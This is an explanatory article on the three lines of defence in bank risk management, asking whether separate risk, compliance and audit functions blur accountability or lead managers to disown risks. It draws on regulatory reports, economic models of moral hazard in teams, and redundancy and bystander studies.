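# Blurred accountability and managers' ownership of risk under the three lines of defence

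## How the three lines divide responsibility for risk

The three lines of defence is a model for dividing the work of managing risk inside an organisation. The first line is the managers and staff whose business creates the risk, which in a bank means the people who lend, trade and sell. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who set standards for the first line, advise it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board of directors. Most banks and insurers use the model, as do many other companies. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposes it for AI developers.

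Firms adopt the model to settle who does what about risk, but critics think it often makes this less clear. When three groups work on the same risk, the managers who took it can come to treat it as somebody else's job. A British parliamentary commission made this complaint about banks in 2013. Whether it is fair depends partly on what each line should be doing and which line owns the risk.

### Origin and spread

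Nobody has established where the model came from. In *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis*, a doctoral thesis on London financial firms, Zhivitskaya (2015) found writers who suspected a military or sporting origin, but no account of how the idea reached finance. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, described something similar in 1999 without using the name. It listed four forms of oversight that every bank should have: by the board, by people outside the daily running of the business, by direct line supervisors, and by independent risk and audit functions.

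Schuett gives two candidates for the first explicit mention of the three lines of defence, both from 2003. One is a report by the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, and the other is a paper by Roman Kräussl. On Zhivitskaya's reading, Kräussl's paper is an unlikely source of the present model, because its three lines were market discipline, supervision and regulation, and surveillance of the financial system as a whole. These protected the system and did not refer to departments inside a firm. The Financial Services Authority described the present arrangement of business managers, risk functions and internal audit, and reported that a number of firms had already adopted it. Turner (2022), in *Three lines of defence*, infers that firms took up the model before any regulator required it. The term still spread slowly, and one chairman of a risk committee told Zhivitskaya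 that he had heard little of it until 2007 or 2008, after twelve or thirteen years in banking.

The financial crisis of 2008 made the model popular, and the Institute of Internal Auditors codified it in a position paper in 2013. When the institute revised its version in 2020, it dropped the word "Defence", put more emphasis on the board and asked for more cooperation between the lines, according to FMSB's *The 3 Lines Model* (2023), a review by an industry standards body for wholesale markets. In Schuett's account of the revised version, the first and second lines both belong to management, while internal audit is outside it and answers to the board. A dispute between a business head and the risk department therefore begins within management.

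Reported adoption is high, but the figures come from internal auditors, who have a stake in the model because they are its third line. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of whom said that their organisation followed the model as the institute describes it. That figure excludes respondents who did not know the model, so it probably overstates adoption. In a survey published in 2021, 88% of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland reported that they had implemented the model, and the figure for financial institutions was 96%. An auditor can also truthfully report that a firm has three lines even if its departments disagree about what each line does, and FMSB notes wide variation in how financial firms have put the model into practice.

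### One loan product, from proposal to audit

Suppose a bank's consumer lending division wants to offer high-interest, unsecured loans to self-employed people, whose incomes are hard to verify. Some borrowers would default, some applicants would lie about their earnings, and some sales staff would be tempted to lend to people who cannot afford to repay.

The first constraint on the lending division is the bank's risk appetite, which the board sets before the division makes its proposal. *Corporate governance* (2026), a chapter of the Basel Committee's current guidelines, defines risk appetite as the total level and types of risk that a bank is willing to assume. The board sets it together with senior management and the chief risk officer, who heads the risk function in the second line. The risk function then develops the limits that put the appetite into practice, subject to the board's review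 and approval, according to the 2015 Basel principles as reproduced by Better Regulation, a database of financial rules. So the lending division might start with a ceiling on its total unsecured lending. The Central Bank of Bahrain, whose rulebook also uses the three lines, says that business units manage risks "within assigned limits of risk exposure".

Within those limits, the division does most of the risk management. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), a companion chapter on losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events, lists the first line's tasks. Business units should identify and assess their risks, set up controls, test whether the controls work, and report the residual risk, which is whatever the controls don't remove. They should also report when they lack the staff, tools or training to do this. In the loan example, the division might require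 tax records from every applicant as a control against invented income. Some forged records would still get through, and the division would have to estimate and report that residual risk. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, explain that the model places these duties with the business because its staff handle the transactions every day, know where the process is weak, and can catch a fault early.

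The proposal then goes to the second line. Risk staff form their own view of the risks and controls, and they challenge the division's assessment with enough authority to get it changed. They might object that the default estimate is based on a run of good years, ask for a recession scenario, and press for a smaller maximum loan. The Basel Committee expects them to keep evidence that they challenged effectively. Compliance staff, also in the second line, would review whether the advertising and affordability checks meet legal requirements.

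The next step in the example, approval, causes the most trouble. The Basel Committee's 2014 draft principles called for banks to obtain the risk function's approval for new products. In its comments on the draft, the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC, 2015) endorsed the requirement but added that the business line, not the risk function, should ideally have primary responsibility for managing the risk. On this view, the risk department's signature permits the lending division to take the risk, but the division remains responsible for managing it. A busy head of lending may instead take the signature to mean that the risk department is now responsible.

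Internal audit comes in later and has played no part in this work, because the Basel Committee bars auditors from developing or operating anything in the first two lines. Auditors choose what to examine through a risk assessment, which Arndorfer and Minto say they carry out at least once a year. A product that looks routine may therefore go unaudited for some time. When the auditors do examine it, they review the division's controls and the risk department's review of those controls, including whether that review was independent. They later check whether managers have fixed the problems.

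The board receives separate reports about the loan. The chief risk officer tells the board's risk committee how much of each limit the bank has used, which limits it has breached and what managers plan to do about the breaches. Internal audit reports go to the audit committee, which should see that senior management corrects the faults. Compliance has its own reporting line to the board, according to the Financial Stability Institute's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023), a summary of the 2015 principles. The board or its risk committee must approve any dismissal of the chief risk officer, which gives some protection to an officer who has refused profitable business. Under the Basel guidelines, the board remains responsible for work it delegates to its committees.

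### What it means to own a risk

If the self-employed borrowers default in large numbers, five or six groups of people will have looked at the loan beforehand. The Basel Committee's answer to whose risk it was has hardly changed in a decade. Its October 2014 draft, *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2014), gives the business line "ownership" of risk, meaning it "acknowledges and manages" the risk its own activities create. The final version, *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), came out the following July with strengthened guidance on the roles of business units, risk teams and auditors. The consolidated guidelines of January 2026 repeat the ownership sentence word for word.

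That sentence covers the business's duty to acknowledge and manage a risk, but not any duty to answer for the result. The Basel Committee includes accountability elsewhere in the 2026 chapter, where it describes business units as "responsible and accountable for the ongoing management" of the risks they take.

Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, and accountability is the duty to answer for the outcome to somebody who can impose consequences. A risk owner has both duties, and so must manage the risk and answer for how it turns out. In a lending division, an analyst is responsible for estimating defaults, but the head of lending is accountable for the losses, even if the analyst's estimates were poor. The risk department is accountable for the quality of its challenge, but that does not make it accountable for the loans.

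Writers do not use these terms consistently. Zhivitskaya cites the political scientist Jonathan Koppell, who separated five meanings of accountability (transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness) because people often meant different things by the word. The Basel Committee uses "responsibilities" for what a board cannot delegate, although "accountability" would be more exact.

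Responsibility for legal compliance is divided in the same way as responsibility for credit losses. According to the 2015 text that Better Regulation reproduces, the board and management are accountable for the bank's compliance, and the compliance function has a supporting role. A bank that breaks a consumer-lending rule therefore cannot treat the breach as the compliance department's failure alone.

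The unit that creates a risk does not always own it. In *Three Lines of Defense*, the NCUA, which regulates American credit unions, treats any unit that is accountable for a risk as a business unit, whether or not that unit created the risk. Its example is an electronic payments service that creates a data security risk, for which a separate function in the IT department may be accountable. The loan could work the same way, with the lending division owning the defaults and IT owning the security of the online application form. Because one product's risks can have several owners, somebody has to write down who owns each risk.

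The Basel wording also does not specify whether a risk owner is a person. It refers to the "business line" and "business units", which are parts of an organisation and cannot be penalised through pay or career prospects as a manager can. Some organisations make the owner a person in their own rules. The University of Oregon's *risk owner roles and responsibilities* defines the owner as a member of the senior leadership who is the accountable contact and coordinates the people who own parts of the risk. Several countries have also assigned duties to named senior managers by law.

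### Blurred accountability and abdication

Critics of the three lines tend to confuse two failures of ownership. The first is blurred accountability, where it is unclear who is responsible for a risk. The second is abdication, where the risk has a known owner who leaves others to manage it.

If forged tax records caused heavy losses in the loan example, blurred accountability might let each group blame another and produce a document to support its claim. The lending division could blame the operations team that checked the documents, operations could blame the checking standard that the risk department wrote, and the risk department could blame the division that asked for a faster process.

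The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, fined Citigroup $400 million and, as Turner recounts, identified "an absence of clearly defined roles and responsibilities" among the faults in the bank's internal controls. The regulator ordered Citigroup to document the responsibility and accountability for risk management in each front-line unit and each independent risk unit. Citigroup is probably not the only organisation with this problem. Turner also cites a poll of 113 compliance, risk and audit executives by the trade publication Compliance Week and the firm Riskonnect. Asked about their organisation's ability to map each risk, requirement and control to a specific person or role, 61% were only "somewhat confident" and another 15% were not confident. The poll is small and measured confidence rather than the state of anyone's records,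 but the respondents' jobs require them to know who is responsible for each risk.

Adding layers to the three lines can blur accountability further. Some large firms have set up control offices inside the business, known as line 1.5 or 1B, to help managers with their risk duties. FMSB warns that splitting lines in this way can dilute or fragment responsibility.

A manager can abdicate responsibility for a risk even when it is clear who is responsible. The head of lending may be named in her job description as the owner of the new loan, and all her colleagues may know this. Yet she sends the proposal to the risk department without studying the default estimates, waits for approval, and considers the matter closed. If the risk staff miss something, nobody who knows the customers has looked for it.

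The Bank of England described this pattern in its Financial Stability Report of July 2015. In a passage that Zhivitskaya quotes, the Bank wrote that one root cause of misconduct in financial markets was internal controls that relied more heavily on the second and third lines than on heads of trading or desk heads, who directly manage groups of traders. The regulator's brief diagnosis does not establish what desk heads themselves believed about their duties. Turner identifies a more ordinary way this can happen: when a bank moves second-line staff into a business unit to help with controls, the unit's managers may pass the responsibility on to them. Evidently with this danger in mind, the Basel Committee wants the risk function to encourage business managers to assess risk critically, so that they do not rely only on the risk function's surveillance.

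Blurred accountability and abdication need different remedies. A clearer chart of duties, of the kind the American regulator demanded from Citigroup, can cure blurred accountability. It would do little for the head of lending, who already knows that the risk is hers and would need a reason to act on it. To help tell the two failures apart, a firm can ask who owns a risk and what that person has done about it lately. If colleagues give different names, accountability is blurred. If they all give the same name, and that person can only describe what the risk department did, the owner has abdicated.

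## The charge that separate risk functions let managers disown risk

The best-known criticism of the three lines of defence came from British politicians. According to the UK Parliament's announcement, *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* (2013), Parliament set up a commission in July 2012 to inquire into standards and culture in banking. The immediate cause was the scandal over bank staff manipulating Libor, a benchmark interest rate. In its June 2013 report, the commission put the peak cash cost of rescuing British banks at £133 billion.

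In paragraph 20 of the conclusions of *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards criticised the three lines of defence. Many banks had adopted the model with regulators' encouragement, and it appeared to have promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". The Commission said that responsibilities had become blurred, accountability had been diluted, and officers in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge front-line staff effectively. Much of the system had become box-ticking, in which people followed procedures without using their judgement.

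The commission did not say in this paragraph who had blurred the responsibilities, so critics of the model and critics of the banks can both cite it. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, whose members work in the third line, took it as a criticism of banks for blurring the lines, and welcomed the report. Another of the commission's conclusions supports that reading, because it attributes past failures partly to blurred lines and partly to the dominance of front-line staff, whom banks paid for bringing in revenue. The commission wanted the lines kept separate. But it also criticised the model, complaining that "fashionable management school theory" had lent credibility to chaotic systems.

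### How bankers passed responsibility on

The Parliamentary Commission also warned that mixing the duties of front-line and compliance staff "risks absolving the front line from responsibility for risk". It gave the example of product development, where compliance staff who help to design a product find it harder to control that product independently later. If a compliance officer had helped to write the affordability check for the loans to self-employed people, she would later be reviewing her own work, and the head of lending could answer any criticism by saying that compliance had designed the check. The commission wanted every individual in a bank to be responsible for obeying the letter and spirit of regulation. It added that a compliance department would struggle to carry this duty alone because large banks are so complex.

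Banks also left responsibility with people outside the firm. For years they mis-sold payment protection insurance, which was meant to cover a borrower's repayments after illness or the loss of a job. The commission said senior executives kept to their own narrow interpretation of the regulator's detailed rules and neglected the broader duty to treat customers fairly. It concluded that banks "appeared to outsource their responsibility to the regulator". It also said regulators had been complicit, because they accepted narrow conformity to rules as evidence of prudent conduct. The regulator is not one of the three lines, but critics say managers treat checkers inside the bank the same way, satisfying the letter of their rules and treating anything the rules miss as the checkers' problem.

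The commission was harshest about the industry's leaders, who had benefited from an "accountability firewall" between themselves and misconduct lower down. Most pleaded ignorance, and the commission suspected that some of it was deliberate. Senior executives knew that nobody would punish them for what they could not see, so they "promptly donned the blindfolds". Those who could not claim ignorance argued that everyone had been party to the decision, so no individual was to blame. The commission called this "the Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects committed the crime together.

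The commission did not blame the three lines for either excuse, and executives in a bank with no risk department could use both. The model could still make the second excuse easier, because when a risk department has approved a loan product, the head of lending can also point to that department's part in the decision.

### Three claims in one charge

Critics of the three lines often conflate the complaints of blurred accountability and abdication with a third complaint, moral hazard between lines. This is the claim that having a risk department makes managers careless, because they expect it to catch their mistakes or share the blame.

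The head of lending could fail in any of these ways. She might sincerely believe that the IT department owned the risk of forged tax records. She might know the risk was hers but ignore it because her bonus depended on the number of loans. Or she might have checked the records carefully when the bank had no risk department, and stopped once it had one. In the first two cases she would probably be just as careless if the bank closed its risk department.

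### Disputes over who owns a risk

Blurred accountability has the most support among the critics. The commission asserted it outright, and Zhivitskaya, discussing the commission's paragraph, offered a reason for it. Banks had felt safe because three separate groups were supposed to ensure that staff treated risks properly. But, she wrote, "when there are several people in charge – no one really is". She presented this as a possible argument, not as a finding from her interviews.

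Banks could also get conflicting advice about which departments belonged in which line. Zhivitskaya compared diagrams and definitions of the model from large accounting and consulting firms. PwC placed human resources in the first line, while KPMG placed it in the second. McKinsey put compliance in the third line with audit in 2012, then put both in the second two years later. "Compliance" also covers different jobs. Someone who checks a new customer's form against the money-laundering rules is doing first-line work, in Zhivitskaya's view, while the head of compliance, who oversees the policy, is in the second line. A bank that assigns a risk to "compliance" may therefore leave unclear which line is responsible for it. Still, the four big accounting firms all placed business units in the first line, so their disagreements cast more doubt on where support departments belong than on whether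 a lending division owns the risk in its loans.

The complaint was still being made a decade after the commission reported, when FMSB listed "disputed accountabilities" among the difficulties the model had contributed to, along with siloed knowledge and excessive duplication. FMSB's view carries some weight because it is an industry body and offers its review to help firms assess their own arrangements. The review is evidence that disputes occur, but it does not show how often or whether they lead to losses.

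Simon Ashby, Tommaso Palermo and Michael Power made a more cautious criticism in their *Risk culture interim report*, a study of the shared habits and attitudes with which staff handle risk. They interviewed senior risk staff at nine major financial organisations, and the important problems seemed to arise between the first and second lines. They suggested that the distinction between the lines, which many people take for granted, "may not be helpful" in advancing the debate about risk culture. They did not claim that the distinction makes managers careless. Their interviewees worked in risk, so they would have seen disputes between the two lines mainly from one side.

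### Owners with little reason to act

Other critics focus on whether the owner of a risk has any reason to manage it. Paul Sweeting, a writer on financial risk management whom Zhivitskaya quotes, described three ways in which the first two lines can work together. In one, which he called "offence and defence", the business tries to maximise gains and the risk function tries to minimise risk. Sweeting wrote in 2011 that "there is no incentive for the first-line units to consider risk", while the risk function has an incentive to stifle any risk-taking, including the risks that an organisation must take to earn a return.

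In the loan proposal, for example, if the head of lending expects the risk department to cut whatever maximum loan she suggests, she may ask for more than she thinks sensible. The risk department learns to expect inflated requests and cuts them harder. The final figure then depends on how well each side bargains, and neither has tried to work out how much a self-employed borrower can safely repay. Both would still agree that the lending division owns the loans.

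This report cites Sweeting's account second-hand. Zhivitskaya did not expect to find the pattern in its pure form in the organisations she studied, because the financial crisis had made risk management more important and firms commonly encourage the lines to cooperate. It is better understood as an extreme that some firms may approach, particularly where pay depends on sales.

Sweeting's two alternatives also have drawbacks. Under "policy and policing", the risk function writes policies and monitors whether the business follows them. This is less confrontational, but it allows the box-ticking that the commission criticised. Under the "partnership model", risk staff sit with business teams and talk to them constantly, so that both sides pursue returns within an acceptable level of risk. Zhivitskaya pointed out that risk staff also need some distance, or they may miss problems and come to regard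 departures from the rules as normal. Bringing the lines together to give managers a reason to think about risk may also make ownership less clear, since the risk staff have helped to make the decisions, but separating the lines to clarify ownership may set them against each other.

Arndorfer and Minto attribute the neglect to pay. They write that many experts regard the first line as the most important control, but its control duties conflict with the main objective of most people in it, which is to earn revenue and profit for the bank. In the past, managers emphasised financial targets over control targets and set pay accordingly. Their example is UBS, the Swiss bank that suffered heavy losses on American mortgages. Its investment bank built up large positions in mortgage-backed securities without adequate controls or financial reporting. The information was diluted in general reports,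 and top management did not learn the true exposure.

Arndorfer and Minto ask how a bank should pay a trader who meets every control objective but brings in no revenue. They suggest that bonuses should be a small part of pay, and that nobody should receive one before meeting a mandatory control objective. Their proposal would give the owner of a risk a personal reason to manage it, without changing the risk department.

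The Parliamentary Commission gave similar reasons for misconduct in branches and on trading floors. Retail banks rewarded front-line staff highly for selling products, and staff who did not sell faced pressure and possible dismissal. Some senior executives did not know how strongly their bank's schemes encouraged mis-selling. Higher up, many bankers were making what the commission called a one-way bet. They won a huge amount if things went well and slightly less if things went badly, while taxpayers and others paid for the loss. The commission wanted to assign key responsibilities to named senior people and defer much more of their pay.

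Pay explains why a manager might neglect a risk she knows is hers, but it doesn't show that the risk department contributed to the neglect. A bank with no second line that paid its lenders by volume would have the same problem. The Bank of England's 2015 complaint about over-reliance on the second and third lines is closer to a criticism of the model, but it does not establish that desk heads would have been more careful without a second line.

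### Whether the risk function causes the neglect

Few critics state plainly that having a separate risk function makes managers less careful. Zhivitskaya comes close when she suggests that several lines of defence diffuse responsibility instead of making the system more rigorous. One non-executive director told her that the model was useful, but objected to it when "fundamentally the responsibility for the risk gets taken away from the business". Three years after her thesis, she and Howard Davies, a former chairman of the Financial Services Authority, wrote in the abstract of *Three Lines of Defence: A Robust Organising Framework, or Just Lines in the Sand?* (Davies and Zhivitskaya, 2018) that "some argue" that spreading responsibility in this way reduces accountability and effectiveness. They ask whether the model creates a false sense of security, and describe its effectiveness as untested.

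The commission warned about absolving the front line, but it blamed the blurring of duties between the front line and compliance. It recommended giving risk, compliance and audit officers more authority and independence, which it would hardly have done if it thought that a strong second line makes managers careless. Arndorfer and Minto write that the model "might indeed have exacerbated basic corporate governance weaknesses", but their explanation is that a general-purpose model may not suit the peculiarities of banking and its regulation. They propose adding external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line, so they evidently do not think that extra checkers are the main problem.

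Even so, a critic can build a reasonable case from points these authors make. Banks pay a manager for revenue and seldom punish her for losses that appear years later. A risk department examines her proposals and signs them. Even if she is neither dishonest nor confused, she has reason to leave close study of the risks to that department. Doing so gives her more time to sell, makes her less likely to find a reason not to go ahead, and provides a document she can produce if the loans fail.

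The *Risk culture survey*, conducted by the trade publication Risk.net and the advisory firm Catalyst, offers some indirect support. It covered more than 130 risk managers. Asked who was accountable for risk culture at their firm, 72% named the risk function and only 28% named business lines and other corporate functions. Practitioners who commented on the results found this startling, since most risks arise in the first line. The answers suggest that people can come to see the second line as the owner of something that begins in the business. But accountability for a firm's culture is different from ownership of a particular loan. The respondents were also risk managers, and heads of lending might have answered differently. The survey does not show how carefully heads of lending checked their loans.

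The commission's own evidence weakens the causal claim. It found that risk and control functions often lacked capability and standing, and that people in the business regarded them as an impediment. A manager who thinks the risk department is weak has little reason to expect it to catch her errors. She could still use its signature as an excuse after a loss, and it may protect her just as well as one from a department she respects. On this evidence, it is more plausible that managers expect to share the blame than that they expect the department to catch their errors. These two kinds of moral hazard need different remedies, because a more capable risk department would catch more errors but its approval would also give a manager a better excuse.

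Cases in which the second line failed do not settle the matter either. At Société Générale, the French bank, the trader Jérôme Kerviel kept unauthorised positions for more than a year. Arndorfer and Minto recount that back-office and risk control staff asked several times about irregularities in his trades, but did not press him hard enough when he gave false answers. This is good evidence that those staff challenged him too weakly. Showing moral hazard would also require evidence that his managers supervised him less closely because they relied on those departments.

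A better test would compare similar managers in firms with and without a separate risk function, but firms without one are hard to find. Zhivitskaya cites a 2012 statement by KPMG that the vast majority of British financial firms used the three lines, and a 2015 survey by EY in which 74% of insurers had formally adopted them. Many of the remaining insurers probably had risk departments too. Comparing the same bank before and after it strengthened its second line would be little better, because many banks did this after the 2008 crisis, when regulators were also becoming stricter and boards more cautious. Banks that take larger risks may also hire more risk staff, which could make the staff look like the cause of the risk-taking. A researcher would need to find a change in the second line that was unrelated to how risky the business was, and then measure how carefully managers checked their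 own decisions.

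## How a second checker can reduce the first one's care

A risk department makes a firm less safe if managers respond by taking less care and the department's checks don't fully make up for it. A small model, created for this reference with invented numbers, shows when this would happen.

### A model of a manager and a checker

Suppose the head of lending is designing the loan for self-employed borrowers. The design may have a flaw, such as an income check that forged tax records can pass. The model has five parts:

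- If she takes no care, a flaw arises with probability p.
- She chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which cuts that probability to p(1 − e).
- Effort costs her ce²/2 in time and forgone sales, so each extra bit of care costs more than the one before.
- The risk department catches a share q of flaws, and the bank fixes those before they do any harm.
- A flaw that the department misses causes a loss L, and she bears a share s of it through lower pay or damaged prospects.

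Her expected cost is spL(1 − e)(1 − q) + ce²/2. Each extra unit of effort saves her spL(1 − q) in expected penalties and costs her ce. She does best where the two are equal:

e = k(1 − q), where k = spL/c

With no second line, her effort would be k, as long as k is no more than 1, the maximum effort. The residual risk is the chance that a flaw arises and the department misses it, which is p(1 − e)(1 − q).

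Let p = 0.2, L = 100, s = 0.05 and c = 1.25, which makes k equal to 0.8. With no second line, the head of lending makes an effort of 0.8 and the residual risk is 4%. If the bank adds a risk department that catches half of all flaws, carelessness costs her half as much, so she halves her effort to 0.4. Flaws then arise 12% of the time instead of 4%, and the department misses half of them, so the residual risk rises to 6%. The bank's expected loss rises from 4 to 6, while the effort she saves is worth only 0.3. The bank also has to pay for the risk department.

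| Arrangement | Manager's effort | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| No second line | 0.80 | 4.0% |
| Second line catches 50% of flaws | 0.40 | 6.0% |
| Second line catches 75% | 0.20 | 4.0% |
| Second line catches 90% | 0.08 | 1.8% |
| Second line catches 50%, and its approval cuts the manager's share of the loss to 0.03 | 0.24 | 7.6% |
| Second line catches 50%, and the manager pays for every flaw, caught or not | 0.80 | 2.0% |

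For any k between one half and 1, a second line is better than none only if q is greater than 2 − 1/k. If k is 0.8, for example, the department must catch more than 75% of flaws.

So far the head of lending has relied on the department only to catch her errors. If its signature also gives her an excuse, so that her share of the loss falls from 0.05 to 0.03, she cuts her effort to 0.24 and the residual risk reaches 7.6%. A mediocre checker that provides an excuse therefore makes things considerably worse, but a very good one can still make up for it. The share of flaws the department must catch to match the 4% risk the bank had without it rises only slightly, to about 78%.

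Managers may also overestimate the checker. If the head of lending believes the department catches 90% of flaws when it catches 50%, her effort is only 0.08 and the residual risk is 9.2%. This is one way to understand the parliamentary commission's complaint about a misplaced sense of security.

### When a second line always helps

A weak second line does no harm if managers were not very careful to begin with. If x = 1 − q is the share of flaws that gets past the department, the residual risk is p(x − kx²), which changes with x at the rate p(1 − 2kx). Since x is never more than 1, this rate cannot be negative when k is one half or less. In that case, every improvement in the department's catch rate reduces the residual risk, even from a catch rate of zero.

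A manager who would prevent no more than half of all flaws by herself cannot reduce her care enough to cancel the benefit of a second line. If k is 0.2, the residual risk is 16% with no second line. A second line that catches half of the flaws lowers it to 9%, even though the manager halves her already small effort.

This is a problem for critics of the three lines, who often say that banks reward managers for revenue and seldom punish them for losses. That amounts to saying that k is low, and if so, even a mediocre risk department would make those banks safer. Moral hazard between lines does the most damage where managers would otherwise have been careful, but the critics usually describe managers who have little reason to be careful.

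### When checking makes managers more careful

In the model, the head of lending takes less care because she pays nothing for a flaw that the risk department catches. If the bank instead charges her the same amount for every flaw, caught or not, her effort returns to 0.8, because the department's checks no longer reduce what she pays. The checks still protect the bank, and the residual risk falls to 2%.

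If she loses more from a caught flaw than from a missed one, a better checker makes her more careful. With the numbers above, she loses 5 from a missed flaw. If she loses 6 from a caught one and the department catches half, her effort rises to 0.88 and the residual risk falls to 1.2%. A caught flaw could easily hurt her more even without a formal penalty, because it embarrasses her immediately in front of colleagues, whereas a missed one may come to light years later, when she has moved to another job. The drawback is that she then has a reason to hide flaws from the risk staff, which she wouldn't have if the two losses were equal.

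Risk staff can also make care easier. Giving the lending division good data on defaults and a reliable way to verify income might halve c. The head of lending's effort would then be 0.8 even if the risk department caught half of all flaws and there was no charge for the ones it caught. The residual risk would again be 2%.

### Why people who share a task do less

Only one person in the model can slacken, but Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams in which every member can. The members share what they produce together, and nobody can observe how hard each of them worked. Suppose two partners split their profits equally, and an hour of extra checking would save the partnership £100 but be £60 worth of trouble for the partner who did it. She would receive only £50 of the saving, so she does not check, although the two partners together would gain from it.

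No rule that shares out all of a team's output can solve this problem. Border (2004) explains why in *Moral hazard in teams*, lecture notes that fill in Holmstrom's proof. Because nobody knows who shirked, the rule has to cut everybody's pay when output falls, by enough to deter each of them. But one person's shirking reduces output by only about the size of one of those cuts, so the team would have to throw away the money from the others.

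Holmstrom's solution is to pay each team member a set amount if output reaches the target and nothing if it falls short, with somebody outside the team keeping any unpaid money. A bank could similarly cancel the bonuses of both the head of lending and the chief risk officer whenever a bad loan product gets through, with shareholders keeping the savings.

This would be hard to apply to lending, where a sound product can lose money in a recession. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* points out that such harsh penalties do not work when the link between effort and results is uncertain. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that Holmström's solution does not generally hold for people who dislike risk, as most employees presumably do.

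If the risk department records each flaw it finds, the bank also has information that Holmstrom's team lacks. It can see what the lending division sent over and judge the division and the department separately. The free-rider problem is therefore likely to be worst where the lines settle disagreements informally and keep no record.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees with several duties, some easier to measure than others. Their example was a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking because the tests did not measure them. In general, stronger rewards for one task draw attention away from the others, and sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage. In a lending department, it is easier to count the loans than to measure how much thought the head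 of lending gave to forged tax records.

Two of their results apply to the three lines, and they support different conclusions. The first is that an employer should never make two people jointly responsible for the same task, meaning that the pay of both depends on it. When someone's pay depends on an uncertain result, the employer has to compensate them for the risk. With joint responsibility, the employer pays this compensation twice and gets no more work done. This supports giving each risk a single owner.

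The second is that the employer should give the tasks that are hardest to monitor to one person and the easiest to another. The employer can then reward the second person strongly without tempting anybody to neglect the first person's work. This supports taking risk management away from the people who sell loans and giving it to a separate risk function that does much more than challenge.

Neither result is enough to decide how a bank should organise itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom warned that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to divide up work, and that a firm cannot always separate quality from output. A loan officer, for example, decides how carefully to examine a borrower while making the sale. They also assumed that one person's attention to a task is a perfect substitute for another's. This leaves out the main reason for a second line, that someone with a different view may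 see what the first person missed.

### Feeling less responsible

The head of lending in the model calculates how much care it is in her interest to take. People may also take less care without calculating anything, because the presence of others makes them feel less responsible. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had participants overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Each believed that either no one else, one other person or four others could hear it. Those who thought others were present felt less responsible and were slower to report it. Of those who believed they were alone with the victim, 85% responded, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear.

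In some groups of three, the researchers told participants that the other listener was a premedical student who worked in emergency wards. This made no important difference to how quickly they reported the seizure, which suggests that confidence in the other listener's skill was not what held them back. In the model, diffusion of responsibility is therefore closer to a fall in s, the manager's share of the blame, than to a rise in q, the checker's skill. It could affect even a manager who thinks poorly of the risk department.

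The experiment applies only loosely to firms. Nobody had given the bystanders the job of helping, and they had to react to a single emergency among strangers. A head of lending has a stated duty, works on a product for months and knows the people who will review it. The bystanders were more like staff in a firm where nobody has settled who owns a risk, so the experiment is better evidence that blurred accountability leads to inaction than that a known owner will neglect a risk.

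### Extra guards at nuclear sites

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire, partly because of "social shirking". Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains this as people becoming less reliable because they believe that others will do the job. This can happen with guards, but not with mechanical backups such as spare pumps.

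Sagan illustrated the danger with assumed figures. A guard working alone was 75% effective, and each additional guard lowered every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six was useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, assumed instead that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force then became much more effective than it ever did under Sagan's assumption, and it never collapsed. With a reduction of 5%, its effectiveness rose to nearly 100% and stayed there.

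Bunn noted that no public data showed which of these curves was right. He also explained why extra guards might make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. If they had enough colleagues to win, they would be more likely to stay and fight. A manager might likewise take more trouble to report a dangerous loan if she thought the risk department had the authority to stop it.

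Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's argument and concluded that shirking alone made security inefficient but did not make it backfire. That result depends on how much the guards shirk. In the simulation, each guard is 70% effective when the force is 20% larger than necessary and 55% effective when it is twice the necessary size. The slightly oversized force therefore has 84% of the power the site needs, and the doubled force has 110%. A small surplus of guards leaves the site less secure than no surplus would, but a large surplus makes it more secure. Similarly, a risk department can be worse than none if it is weak and better than none if it is strong.

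Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, turned Sagan's warning into a short mathematical model. Everyone in a team watches for the same error, and all are punished if they all miss it. Each person takes less care as the team grows. Whether the larger team is still safer depends on how quickly the last bit of care gets easier as people cut back. If it gets easier quickly, they cut back only a little, and the extra checkers more than make up for it.

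In Cheng's model all the checkers become less careful, whereas the risk department in the loan example always catches the same share of flaws. A real risk department may behave more like Cheng's checkers. If risk staff trust the lending division and skim its proposals, they will catch fewer flaws than the head of lending expects.

### Experiments with two checkers

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task as part of a team than they would alone. This need not cancel out the benefit of a second person. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of two inspectors who would each find 70% of faults alone. If neither affected the other, they would find 91% between them. Each would have to fall to about 45% before the pair did no better than one inspector working alone.

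Some pairs appear to gain nothing from the second checker. Cymek describes two earlier studies in which people verified an automated system's decisions in a chemical plant, and each checked less when working in a pair than when working alone. In one of the studies, the two members of a pair together did not check significantly more decisions than a single person. Two aviation studies also found that pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals, although those researchers did not measure effort and could only guess at the cause.

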